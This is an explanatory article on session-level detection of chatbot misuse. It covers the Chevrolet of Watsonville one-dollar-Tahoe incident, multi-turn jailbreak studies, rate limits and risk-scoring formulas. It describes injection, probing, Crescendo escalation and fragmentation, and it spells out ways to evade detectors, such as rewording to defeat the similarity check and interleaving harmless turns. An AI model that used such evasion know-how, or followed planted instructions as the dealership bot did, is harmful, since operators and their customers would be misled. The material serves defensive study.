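# Detecting chatbot misuse across a whole session: running risk scores, topic drift and the limits of rate limiting

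## What does chatbot misuse look like when it is spread over a conversation?

A chatbot answers written messages with text from a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies put chatbots on their websites to answer questions, book appointments or collect the details of possible customers. Usually a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model, and an operator pays to use it and writes the instructions that fit it to one job. Misuse is any attempt by a user to make the chatbot do something that the operator or the developer does not want.

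Some misuse fits into a single message, but slow misuse is spread over many turns or hours, with messages sent at an ordinary pace. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, and a session is all the turns in one continuous conversation. Many operators set a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens (the word fragments that models process) a user may send in a given time, but this measures volume and ignores content. A session-level detector examines the content and keeps a running risk score for the whole session, updated after each turn from past and present evidence. The main kinds of evidence are injection risk (a score for how far the user is trying to override the operator's instructions in a message) and topic drift (the distance between the conversation's current subject and its starting or permitted one).

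### How earlier messages reach the model

The model keeps nothing of a conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for operators' programmers, calls the interface to the company's models stateless, meaning that the operator's software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes its own interface the same way. At the tenth turn, the model therefore receives the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the nine earlier messages with their replies, and the tenth message as one input. Both companies can also store the conversation themselves, so that the software sends only what is new, but the old turns still go into the model, and OpenAI bills all of them as input.

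*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing attacks that run over several turns, represents each reply as $r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$. The model $M$ produces the reply $r_t$ from the user's new message $q_t$ and the history $H_{t-1}$ of all earlier messages and replies.

A sentence from turn 2 is normally still in the input at turn 12, along with everything the chatbot conceded in between. Zhang and colleagues argue that by the time a user states a harmful request openly, the model may already have accepted parts of the framing, which makes a refusal less likely. The history is also useful to the operator, whose software assembles it and can therefore edit it. Anthropic points out that earlier replies in the history need not have come from the model, and its recent models accept a new operator instruction partway through a conversation, with the same authority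 as the opening one. This allows a context reset, in which the operator removes or replaces earlier turns while the user may go on chatting.

### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, had a chatbot on its website that the software company Fullpath had built on ChatGPT. Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the site. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he asked the bot for a Python script because it was the least car-related request he could think of. The bot wrote one. His screenshots spread, and other people came to test the bot.

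According to VentureBeat, one of them, Chris Bakke, first told the bot to end every response with a phrase declaring it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. Then he offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, which had a starting price of 58,195 dollars. The bot replied, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies", according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*. Business Insider noted that the offer was not legally binding. Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager of the dealership and told the bot what deal to offer. He then haggled the price of a used Chevrolet down from 18,633 to 17,300 dollars, with a luxury weekend included, The Decoder reported.

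Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to get the bot to say silly things and reported that 99% failed, which leaves about thirty successes. Horwitz is Fullpath's chief executive and had a product to defend. A company statement in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* claimed that the bot thwarted all of the more than 3,000 attempts "to hack the chat", which is true only if the one-dollar car incident is not counted as a hack. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused and insisted on talking about cars. Horwitz also told the outlet that the users were "at it for hours".

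Fullpath learned of the incident through an automatic alert about unusual traffic on a client's website. The alert came on a Sunday, the day after White got his script, and traffic volume revealed the misuse only once many people had come to the site.

More than two years later, *Defending LLM chatbots against prompt injection and topic drift* (Moigneu, 2026) opened with the case as a warning to people building small bots. It gives the Tahoe's price as 76,000 dollars and combines Bakke's two steps into one typed line. Moigneu was building a chatbot to collect sales leads for a new service. The bot assesses prospects, asks qualifying questions and records contact details, and a conversation ends in a lead record or a polite redirect. It has no tools and looks up no documents, so an attacker cannot use it to issue a refund or open a customer file. An attacker can still get it to make an absurd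 promise, disclose its instructions or act as a free programming assistant. After a week of reading papers and incident reports, Moigneu concluded that even this simple bot was open to more kinds of attack than he had expected.

### Injection, jailbreak and off-topic use

White's request for a Python script is a case of off-topic use. It was outside the bot's purpose, but it was harmless and needed no trick. The operator pays for the tokens and may look foolish.

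Bakke's binding-offer phrase is prompt injection by a user, a message that tries to override the operator's instructions. It can work because the operator's text and the user's text reach the model in the same input. Willison (2024), who coined the term by analogy with an older attack on databases, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reserve injection for attacks that mix untrusted input with a developer's trusted prompt. A jailbreak tries to get past the safety filters built into the model. Somebody who talks a model into giving weapon instructions has jailbroken it, whether or not an operator had told it to discuss only cars.

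Usage is looser than this. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks software risks, counts any user prompt that changes a model's behavior in unintended ways as prompt injection, according to SC Media. Pillar Security, a security vendor, notes that OWASP therefore counts jailbreaks as injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* uses the term for instructions that an attacker places in outside content the model will read, such as a web page. Moigneu's bot reads no outside content, so only its users can inject prompts. Prompt injection topped OWASP's list of risks for the third time in August 2026, but OWASP defines it broadly, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low.

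These distinctions matter for detection because each measure misses some kinds of misuse. Bakke and Fraser never left the subject of cars, so a measure of topic drift would have registered almost nothing, even as the bot agreed to Bakke's deal for a Tahoe. White's request was as far off the subject as he could make it, but it didn't try to override anything, so a measure of injection risk would have detected little. A jailbreak can escape both measures if the permitted subject is already close to the harmful one, as it might be for a chemistry tutor.

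### Four patterns of slow misuse

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives a formal criterion for misuse that is visible only across the whole conversation. Let $g(t_i)$ be a risk score for turn $i$ taken alone, and let $G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1})$ be a score for the same turn given all earlier turns. A session meets the criterion if it violates a policy as a whole, $g$ stays below its alarm threshold $\tau$ at every turn, and $G$ reaches its own threshold $\theta$ on at least one turn. With a better single-message filter, fewer sessions meet the criterion. Bakke's conversation might well not meet it, because a decent filter could have caught his first message. The paper's five types of risk overlap heavily with four patterns that a defender of a sales bot would meet.

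The plainest form is probing, which means rephrasing a request to find a version that the chatbot will not refuse. A visitor asks the lead bot for its hidden instructions, gets a refusal, and asks again for research purposes or as a hypothetical. The visitor learns from each refusal which wording fails. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a commissioned test attack on a company's support assistant in which the first leak came after 130 refusals. Persistence also helps in laboratory comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues gave five published attack methods the same allowance of turns and retries, some lost much of their advantage, so part of their reported success had come from the amount of searching. A detector must pick out a cluster of similar requests with refusals between them. Customers also rephrase when a bot misunderstands them, but usually the bot has not refused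 them on policy grounds.

A user can also plant an instruction early and draw on it later, as Bakke and Fraser did. Mishra and colleagues call this context poisoning and trace it to chatbots treating earlier turns as trusted context, even though the user wrote half of them. The message that does the damage, such as a one-dollar bid, may look harmless on its own. The evidence is in the earlier message that set a rule for all later replies, so a detector that gives old turns little weight will miss it. Many innocent messages also set rules, such as "keep your answers short from now on".

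Gradual escalation changes the subject in small steps. Its best-known form, Crescendo, steers a harmless conversation toward harmful output by letting context accumulate. Suppose the lead bot works for a home-security firm. A visitor asks what the firm installs, then which weak points the equipment protects, then how burglars get through those weak points, and so on toward a request that the bot would have refused at the start. The signs are that the conversation moves further from its opening subject and, often, that the chatbot refuses less as the requests get worse, but a worried homeowner might ask the first three questions in the same order.

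In the last pattern, the user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and combines the answers afterwards. Mishra and colleagues call this fragmentation, and they describe a related pattern in which someone collects innocuous facts about a person until the facts together identify or expose that person. The session may contain no refusals or escalation, so detection depends on assessing what the answers amount to in combination. This is harder than judging tone or subject, and harder still if the user asks the questions in separate sessions.

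Real conversations mix these patterns. Mishra and colleagues treat their taxonomy as a starting point and have not shown that its types are mutually exclusive.

### Message, session, account

A defender can act on each message separately, typically with a guard model, a separate model that classifies messages or conversations as safe or unsafe. This can block Bakke's opening instruction, but the third question about burglars, read alone, gives no reason for blocking it. A defender can also score all the turns in a session together, which allows a more gradual response. Mishra and colleagues list warnings, added friction, logging for later review and a switch to stricter rules. The defender can go further by resetting the context or ending the session, so that the user can send no more messages in that conversation.

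Account-level action follows a person across sessions. Fullpath took this step within days. In a statement published in The Autopian, it mentioned an update that "identifies and auto bans these types of users", but it did not say how it recognized them. Recognizing users is difficult on a public sales page because anyone can talk to the bot, as Moigneu remarks of his own, and a visitor who has never logged in has no account to ban.

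### Measuring a detector

Suppose the lead bot holds 1,000 sessions in a month and 20 of them are attacks. A session-level detector produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent conversations | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. If a flag stops the conversation, the false positive rate is also called the false refusal rate. Innocent conversations far outnumber attacks, so even at a 5% false positive rate they make up 49 of the 65 flagged conversations. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same detector would flag about thirty innocent conversations for every attack it caught.

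Both rates depend on the threshold, the score at which the detector raises a flag, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three innocent conversations score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.7 catches one attack and flags no innocent conversations, while a threshold of 0.35 catches both attacks and flags one of the three innocent conversations. Because the AUROC is the same at both thresholds, it is convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator can't use it to work out how many customers will be turned away.

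Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per message or per conversation. A filter that wrongly flags one innocent message in a hundred has a false positive rate of 1% per message, but if its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 18% of innocent twenty-turn conversations. None of these figures shows whether a flag came in time. A flag at turn 9 counts as a catch even when the harmful answer came at turn 7.

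## Why do per-user rate limits miss slow misuse?

The easiest defense to add to a small bot like Moigneu's is a rate limit for each visitor, say 20 messages a minute. Operators can enforce one in several ways, depending on what they count.

### What the limits count

A fixed-window limit counts each user's messages and resets the count to zero at the start of every minute. If the limit is 20, the software rejects any further messages until the reset. This is easy to build, but a user can send 20 messages at the end of one minute and 20 more at the start of the next, so 40 get through within seconds.

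A token bucket smooths this out. Its "tokens" are permits to send a message and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models process. The bucket holds at most $C$ permits and gains $r$ new ones per second. If $b$ permits remained after the user's last message, then $t$ seconds later the bucket holds

$$b' = \min(C,\; b + rt).$$

Each message uses one permit, and the software rejects a message if less than one is left. If a user can hold up to 20 permits and gets a new one every three seconds, they can send 20 messages at once but then have to wait three seconds for each further one. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for operators, describes this method and says a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one a second.

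Requests can range from a single word to a whole book, so developers also limit model tokens. Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately, per minute. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company estimates a request's tokens from its number of characters, but counts the operator's maximum reply length instead if that is larger. None of these methods examines the text beyond counting its characters.

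A token limit may not catch a long session, even though the operator's software resends the whole conversation at every turn. Anthropic's standard limits don't count input that its servers read from a cache, and the company advises operators to cache the conversation history. With good caching, turn 30 uses little more of the allowance than turn 3.

The developers' limits also apply to the operator as a whole. OpenAI sets them for organizations and projects, not for individual users. Its lowest paid tier allows 5,000 requests a minute, which all of a bot's visitors share. An operator who wants a limit per visitor has to build it. OpenAI recommends a daily, weekly or monthly cap for each user to guard against "automated and high-volume misuse", with either a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

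All of these schemes count a refusal as an ordinary completed request, so fourteen refused attempts to extract the system prompt use up as many permits as fourteen questions about opening hours.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a visitor wants the bot's hidden instructions and each rewording of the request has a 5% chance of getting them. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

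$$1-(1-p)^k, \qquad p = 0.05.$$

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Time at one message every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 minutes |
| 14 | 51% | 70 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 59 | 95% | 4 hours 55 minutes |

A cap of 20 messages a minute would have allowed 1,400 messages in those 70 minutes, and the visitor sent 14. A visitor could send all 14 in the first minute and stay under the cap. To keep the chance of success below one half, the operator would have to cap each user at 13 messages a day, which a customer with a complicated question could use up in one conversation. At one message every five minutes, the 130 refusals in El Yadini's commissioned test would take only about eleven hours.

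The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepInception, an attack that wraps a harmful request in layers of fiction, with 50 requests to the small open model Vicuna-7B. The attack succeeded on 32% of the requests with one answer per request, and on 66% with five. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each try, five answers should have given 85%. A likely reason for the shortfall is that some requests succeed easily while others almost never do, so extra tries rarely help with the hard ones. The samples are small, though, and the researchers did not repeat the runs.

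A curve that levels off describes this better. According to Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, Yang and colleagues found that the success of multi-turn jailbreaks follows

$$S(k) = A - B\,e^{-ck},$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts, $A$ is the ceiling that success approaches, $A-B$ is the value at zero attempts, and $c$ sets how quickly the curve climbs. Independent tries are the special case $A=B=1$ with $c=-\ln(1-p)$.

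In an invented case, half of all requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half never succeed. The average chance on a first try is again 5%, but now $A=B=0.5$ and $c\approx0.105$. After 14 tries the success rate is 39% instead of 51%, and no amount of retrying raises it above 50%. More than half of the total gain comes in the first seven tries. A ceiling below 100% helps the operator, but it doesn't make a rate limit more useful, because the early tries add the most to the success rate and any workable cap allows them.

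### More tries or more context?

Corll also reports Yang and colleagues' finding that multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn ones. On this view, a long conversation helps an attacker mainly because each turn is another try. Others hold that the earlier turns themselves make the model more likely to comply. Which explanation is right affects what a detector should look for, because a conversation that builds context skillfully may contain none of the refusals that would reveal probing.

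The clearest evidence that retrying alone can work comes from an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues used no attack. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, 100 times each without changing a word. The sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, stayed at the default of Ollama, the software they ran it on. When the researchers took one answer per request, none of the 50 succeeded. With 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one success depended heavily on who was judging:

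| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a language model, scoring refusal, specificity and persuasiveness | 50% |
| Informal manual check | about 42% |

The 100% figure is nearly meaningless because incoherent text also lacks refusal phrases. The lower two figures agree fairly well, and they suggest that the model's refusals made harmful answers rare without ruling them out. Nguyen and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They tested one small model, and nobody has validated their automatic judge for this use. Still, every prompt was identical, so accumulated context didn't contribute to the successes. With a cap of 20 requests a minute, a script could send 100 in five minutes.

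Arguments that context matters often rely on comparisons like the one in *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack that succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time in one. The paper attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from the model's replies. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed 88% of the time, so plain retrying could produce almost the same figure. Real retries usually succeed less often than this calculation predicts, as the DeepInception result showed, so steering may account for some of the 86%, but we can't tell how much from these two figures alone.

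*MultiBreak* (2026) avoids part of this problem by counting each conversation as a single attempt. Conversations still succeeded more often than single prompts written for the same harmful goals, and longer conversations succeeded more often than shorter ones. Some messages that looked benign on their own worked as attacks when sent in sequence. The comparison depends on the quality of the single prompts, which came from a separate attack generator.

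*M2S* (2025) folded existing multi-turn attacks into single long prompts, which often worked as well as the original conversations or better. The material built up over the turns may therefore matter even if the back-and-forth does not, and an attacker who can deliver it all at once needs only one request.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison because they varied the number of tries directly. In the generous setting, each attack ran as its inventors had configured it, with up to 50 exchanges. In the strict setting, it had at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Under the strict limits, the success rate of ActorBreaker, which can switch to a new approach when one fails, fell from 65% to 31% on GPT-4o and from 35% to 15% on GPT-5. The success rate of Crescendo, which escalates gradually, hardly changed, going from 74% to 79% on GPT-4o and from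 24% to 25% on GPT-5.

The results also depend on the choice of judge. Chain of Attack, another of the five methods, scored 81% on GPT-5 in the generous setting by its own standard, but only 21% when all three of the study's judges had to agree. Crescendo was the strongest attack on three of the four models under the strict limits when all three judges had to agree.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped the attacks' components one at a time. The component that writes the messages made the most difference, and the two strongest attacks both write each message in response to the conversation so far, which suggests that context matters. But repeated random runs of Crescendo's one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as runs that each followed a different planned strategy. Repetition could replace deliberate variety, as long as the messages were good.

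Both mechanisms are probably real, but how much each matters varies by attack. ActorBreaker depends on search, while Crescendo gets most of its success from a few well-chosen messages. Corll concludes from the work of Yang and colleagues that a detector should look mainly for persistence, but that would suit ActorBreaker better than Crescendo. A rate limit is poorly suited to stopping either, because an attack that needs only ten exchanges is shorter than many ordinary customer conversations.

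### A test on an attack that consumes computing power

Rate limits should work better against an attack on the resource they protect. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack, using a short string of text that makes a reasoning model keep rechecking its answer. In the strongest case, the average reply to school math problems grew from 424 tokens to 13,346.

In one experiment, a simulated service on one graphics processor received a request every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. One request in ten was an attack, and the rest came from 200 innocent accounts. Per-user limits used a token bucket that allowed 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute. For comparison, another run capped each reply at 8,192 tokens.

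| Condition | Requests in progress at once | Wait for the first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defense | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Attack, per-user rate limits | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Attack, cap on each reply | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |

Per-user limits barely reduced the backlog, and waiting time and speed were slightly worse than with no defense. Miao and colleagues explain that attack requests arrived no more often than innocent ones but did harm through the length of the replies they triggered. Capping reply length therefore helped much more, though it still left nearly three times the normal backlog, and a lower cap would cut off legitimate long answers.

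The set-up implies roughly 100 attack requests in total, or two a minute. If the attacker split them evenly across the 20 accounts, each account sent one request every ten minutes. Miao and colleagues put a typical attack reply at 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, so a single account sending every request would have exceeded the token limit, though it would have stayed far below the request limit. The attacker therefore needed several accounts to avoid the token limit. Someone rewording a refused question needs only one, because those messages and replies are of ordinary length.

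### What rate limits do well

The retry formula also shows that rate limits are effective against attacks that need bulk automation, as long as the attacker cannot spread the work over many accounts. An attack that works once in 10,000 tries needs about 6,900 tries for an even chance of success. A script sending 100 requests a second could make that many in just over a minute, but a cap of 20 a minute would stretch this to nearly six hours, and a cap of 200 a day to about five weeks. Despite their results, Miao and colleagues list per-user limits among the safeguards they recommend.

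Limits also contain costs. Anthropic's three standard tiers cap an operator's spending at 500, 1,000 or 200,000 dollars a month, and OpenAI lets operators set a hard limit. These caps protect the operator's budget, but reaching one can take the chatbot offline for everybody. Anthropic, for example, pauses the service until the next month unless the operator obtains a higher cap. A per-visitor limit makes it harder for one person sending automated requests to use up the whole allowance. It would also have restricted how much free programming help a visitor like Chris White could get from a car dealer's bot, although it would not have stopped him from getting his single Python script.

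### A cooldown after repeated blocks

The simplest way to make a rate limit depend on content is to count only blocked messages. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) proposes this for a programming tutor whose students try to extract complete solutions to their exercises. Filters check each message for known attack phrases and suspicious structure. A further layer counts blocks during the session, and after $T$ in a row the tutor imposes a temporary rate limit or a compulsory cooldown. The tutor also uses an ordinary rate check to flag students for review if they send messages too quickly.

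The rule works well against probing, since a student who rewords a blocked request three times produces the pattern it counts. But it delays slow users only a little. If $T$ is 3 and the cooldown lasts ten minutes, the visitor who sends a message every five minutes would need about 90 minutes for the 14 tries instead of 70. To stop such a visitor, the tutor would need cooldowns that grow longer, or a score that carries evidence forward after each pause.

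The count is also only as accurate as the filter that supplies it. In Maiorano's test, the filters missed 25% of attacks in English and 73% in Portuguese. If misses were independent, the filters would block three attacks in a row about 42% of the time in English and 2% in Portuguese. A student could also break up the run by asking an ordinary question between attacks, because the rule requires consecutive blocks.

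None of the 171 attacks that passed the filters obtained a solution. The model provider's own safety filter stopped 71, and the tutor model refused or redirected the other 100. The session rule would have far more evidence if it also counted those later refusals.

The filters blocked none of the 111 legitimate messages in the test, so innocent students seem unlikely to trigger the cooldown. But a student whose harmless question matches a forbidden phrase may well repeat the phrase when rewording the question, and so could be wrongly blocked several times in a row.

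The cooldown rule blocked no attacks in the test, because the 480 messages were synthetic and tested separately, so blocks could not accumulate over a session. Maiorano does not give a value for $T$. He plans to measure the rule in live use, including its recall, precision (the share of interventions aimed at real attacks), false positives per session and median time before it intervenes.

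## How is injection risk added up from turn to turn?

Maiorano's cooldown rule counts only blocked messages, but a running risk score can also use evidence too weak to justify a block by itself. To build one, a developer needs a way to score each turn and a rule for combining the scores.

### Scoring one turn

Corll built his detector for a proxy, a program that sits between the operator's software and the model and inspects every request. He ruled out asking a language model to judge the messages, because this would add 100 to 500 milliseconds per request, cost money and expose the judging model to prompt injection too. His detector searches the text for phrases instead, and each category of phrase has a weight:

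| Category | Weight | What a matching phrase does |
|---|---|---|
| Role confusion | 0.5 | Tells the model it is now in an unrestricted mode |
| Instruction seeding | 0.4 | Asks the model to keep something for a later message |
| Deferred authority | 0.3 | Claims that an administrator has given permission |
| Escalation probing | 0.3 | Asks the model to try getting around a rule |

The score of turn $i$ is the sum of the weights $w_c$ of all categories that match, up to a maximum of 1:

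$$s_i = \min\Bigl(1,\; \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{matched}(i)} w_c\Bigr).$$

A message that announces an unrestricted mode and claims an administrator's permission scores 0.8. The weights are settings, not probabilities, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean half of such messages are attacks. The detector scans the user's messages and the output of any connected tools, but not the chatbot's replies, so it can't count refusals.

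The proxy blocks a request when the score for the whole conversation reaches 0.7. No single category has a weight that high, so the outcome usually depends on how the proxy combines the scores from each turn.

### Why averaging fails

One natural choice is a weighted average that gives recent turns more influence. In the version Corll examined, the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. If every turn has the same score $s$, the weights cancel:

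$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s}{\sum_i w_i} = s\,\frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i} = s.$$

Twenty suspicious turns therefore get the same score as one. Unequal scores don't help. Replacing every $s_i$ with the largest of them can only raise the total, so

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \le \max_i s_i.$$

The average of the turn scores can't reach the threshold unless at least one turn does, however long the user persists. Corll tested averaging on nine attack conversations he had written himself. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, even though every user message in them matched a pattern.

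### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's replacement starts from the highest turn score and adds to it:

$$R = \min\bigl(1,\; \max_i s_i + \rho m + \delta\,(c-1) + \beta_e + \beta_r\bigr).$$

Here $m$ is the share of turns with a score above zero, and $c$ is the number of different categories matched so far (the $\delta$ term is zero if nothing has matched). The four parameters have these default values:

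| Parameter | Default | When it adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence factor $\rho$ | 0.45 | In proportion to the share of matching turns |
| Diversity factor $\delta$ | 0.15 | For each category after the first |
| Escalation bonus $\beta_e$ | 0.2 | If the scores of at least the last three turns rise strictly |
| Resampling bonus $\beta_r$ | 0.7 | If at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are very similar |

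Corll gives three worked examples, each with four user turns:

| Turn scores | Peak | Persistence | Diversity | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.4125 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two categories) | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.875 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (one category) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | Block |

The weighted average would have given the last conversation 0.5 and let it through.

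The resampling bonus is large enough to block a conversation on its own, and it is the part of the formula aimed most directly at probing. The detector measures similarity by dividing the number of three-word sequences two messages share by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. It counts the messages as very similar if the result is above 0.5. A visitor can easily avoid this by changing a few words. A 20-word message contains 18 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, which leaves a similarity of 15/21, or 0.71. Changing two words that are well apart lowers it to 12/24, or exactly 0.5, which no longer counts. The detector also skips messages shorter than 20 tokens, so a visitor who keeps rewording a one-line request for the system prompt would never trigger the bonus.

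### The test on 10,654 conversations

No public collection of multi-turn prompt injections existed, so Corll built one. He combined 5,529 sentences from the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset, into 579 conversations and added his nine handwritten attacks, for a total of 588. Nearly all of the 10,066 harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

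The formula caught 534 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 innocent conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. The false positives included role-play, fiction with authority figures and discussions of what AI can do.

The recall figure mostly shows how well the formula combines phrases of kinds the detector already looks for, because Corll sorted the attack sentences into four of the detector's own categories. An attacker who avoids such phrases would be caught less often. Corll also labeled 60 conversations as innocent although each contained one injection sentence among harmless turns. The formula let all 60 through, which counted as correct, but a single planted instruction may be all an attacker needs. If Bakke's binding-offer message had matched instruction seeding at 0.4 and his one-dollar bid had matched nothing, the score after two messages would have been 0.4 + 0.45/2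 = 0.625, and the proxy would have allowed the deal.

Of the 54 missed attacks, 15 opened with harmless turns that lowered the share of turns that matched. The other 39 used only phrases with a weight of 0.3. Corll calculates that such a conversation scores 0.75 if every turn matches, which is above the threshold and should have led to a block. Presumably the patterns failed to match some of the turns.

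Corll also varied the persistence factor, $\rho$, from 0.15 to 0.65. Between 0.375 and 0.4, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Corll calls this a phase transition. It happens because a conversation in which every turn matches one category with a weight of 0.3 scores $0.3 + \rho$, which reaches the threshold of 0.7 when $\rho = 0.4$. About 73 attacks crossed the threshold together because many of the assembled conversations had the same score. Real attacks would probably vary more, so recall would rise more gradually. A factor of 0.6 raised recall to 95.9%, with 1.51% false positives.

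The formula's recall was 0% on SafeMTData, whose conversations escalate gradually like Crescendo, and on a set of social-engineering conversations. Corll left both out of his totals as a different kind of problem, since their messages contain no injection phrases. Every turn therefore scores zero, and no way of combining the scores can raise an alarm. This is a serious gap for operators, because Crescendo was the attack that stayed almost as effective when Zhang and colleagues restricted turns and retries. Detecting it requires a model that can analyze what messages mean.

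### Spreading the matches out

Corll drew partly on CUSUM, a method for adding up evidence over time, but his persistence term uses the share of matching turns, which is an average. If every turn scores 0.5, the total is 0.95 after four turns and still 0.95 after twenty. The formula raises the weighted average's upper limit by $\rho$ but doesn't remove it.

Harmless turns also dilute the score. Suppose, as an illustration, that a visitor's messages match role confusion at turns 3, 6, 8 and 10 and match nothing in between. At turn 10 the share is 4/10, and the score is

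$$0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.68.$$

This is the highest score of the session, so the proxy never blocks it. With a peak of 0.5, the share of matching turns has to reach 4/9 before the total reaches 0.7. With a peak of 0.4 the share has to reach 2/3, and with 0.3 it has to reach 8/9. A visitor who mixes in enough ordinary questions can therefore continue indefinitely without being blocked.

The formula can block very short conversations too easily. The proxy applies it from the second user message. If one of the first two messages matches role confusion, the score is 0.5 + 0.45/2 = 0.725, which is enough for a block. If the same phrase comes in the third message after two harmless ones, the score is 0.65, which is not enough. A visitor who opens by asking the bot to play a character could therefore be cut off at the second message, even though the same request would be allowed after some harmless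 chat.

The test was poorly suited to finding this error because every WildChat conversation in it had at least three user turns. If Corll scored only complete conversations, the test would also have missed blocks that a live proxy would make at turn 2 of a longer conversation, and the false positive rate in use could be higher than 1.20%.

### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a total that grows with the number of suspicious turns. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. After each turn, the detector adds the new score and subtracts a fixed allowance $k$, but never lets the total fall below zero:

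$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a chosen level. Here is the visitor from the last example again, with invented settings of $k = 0.1$ and an alarm at 1.0:

| Turn | Turn score | Corll's formula (blocks at 0.7) | CUSUM (alarm at 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
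| 7 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.2 |

CUSUM catches the session at turn 10, but with the same settings it misses an attack that Corll's formula blocks. The conversation in his example, which scored 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, ends with a CUSUM total of only 0.5.

The limit at zero prevents a visitor from building up credit. Without it, twenty harmless turns would take the total to −2, and five messages scoring 0.5 would then only bring it back to zero.

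The allowance $k$ determines which patterns accumulate. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and a visitor sends one message scoring 0.5 every five turns, for an average score of 0.1. Each match raises the total to 0.4, and the next four turns bring it back to zero, so the alarm never triggers. Lowering $k$ to 0.05 would leave a gain of 0.25 per cycle and trigger the alarm at the fourth match, but it would do the same to an innocent conversation with accidental matches at that rate.

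The average score of innocent turns is slightly too low a value for $k$. With that value, the gains and losses in an innocent conversation balance on average, but because the total can't go below zero, chance fluctuations gradually push it up. If turns are independent, the expected total grows roughly with the square root of the number of turns, so it is about three times as high after 50 turns as after five. A value between the innocent average and the attack average avoids this but misses the mildest attacks.

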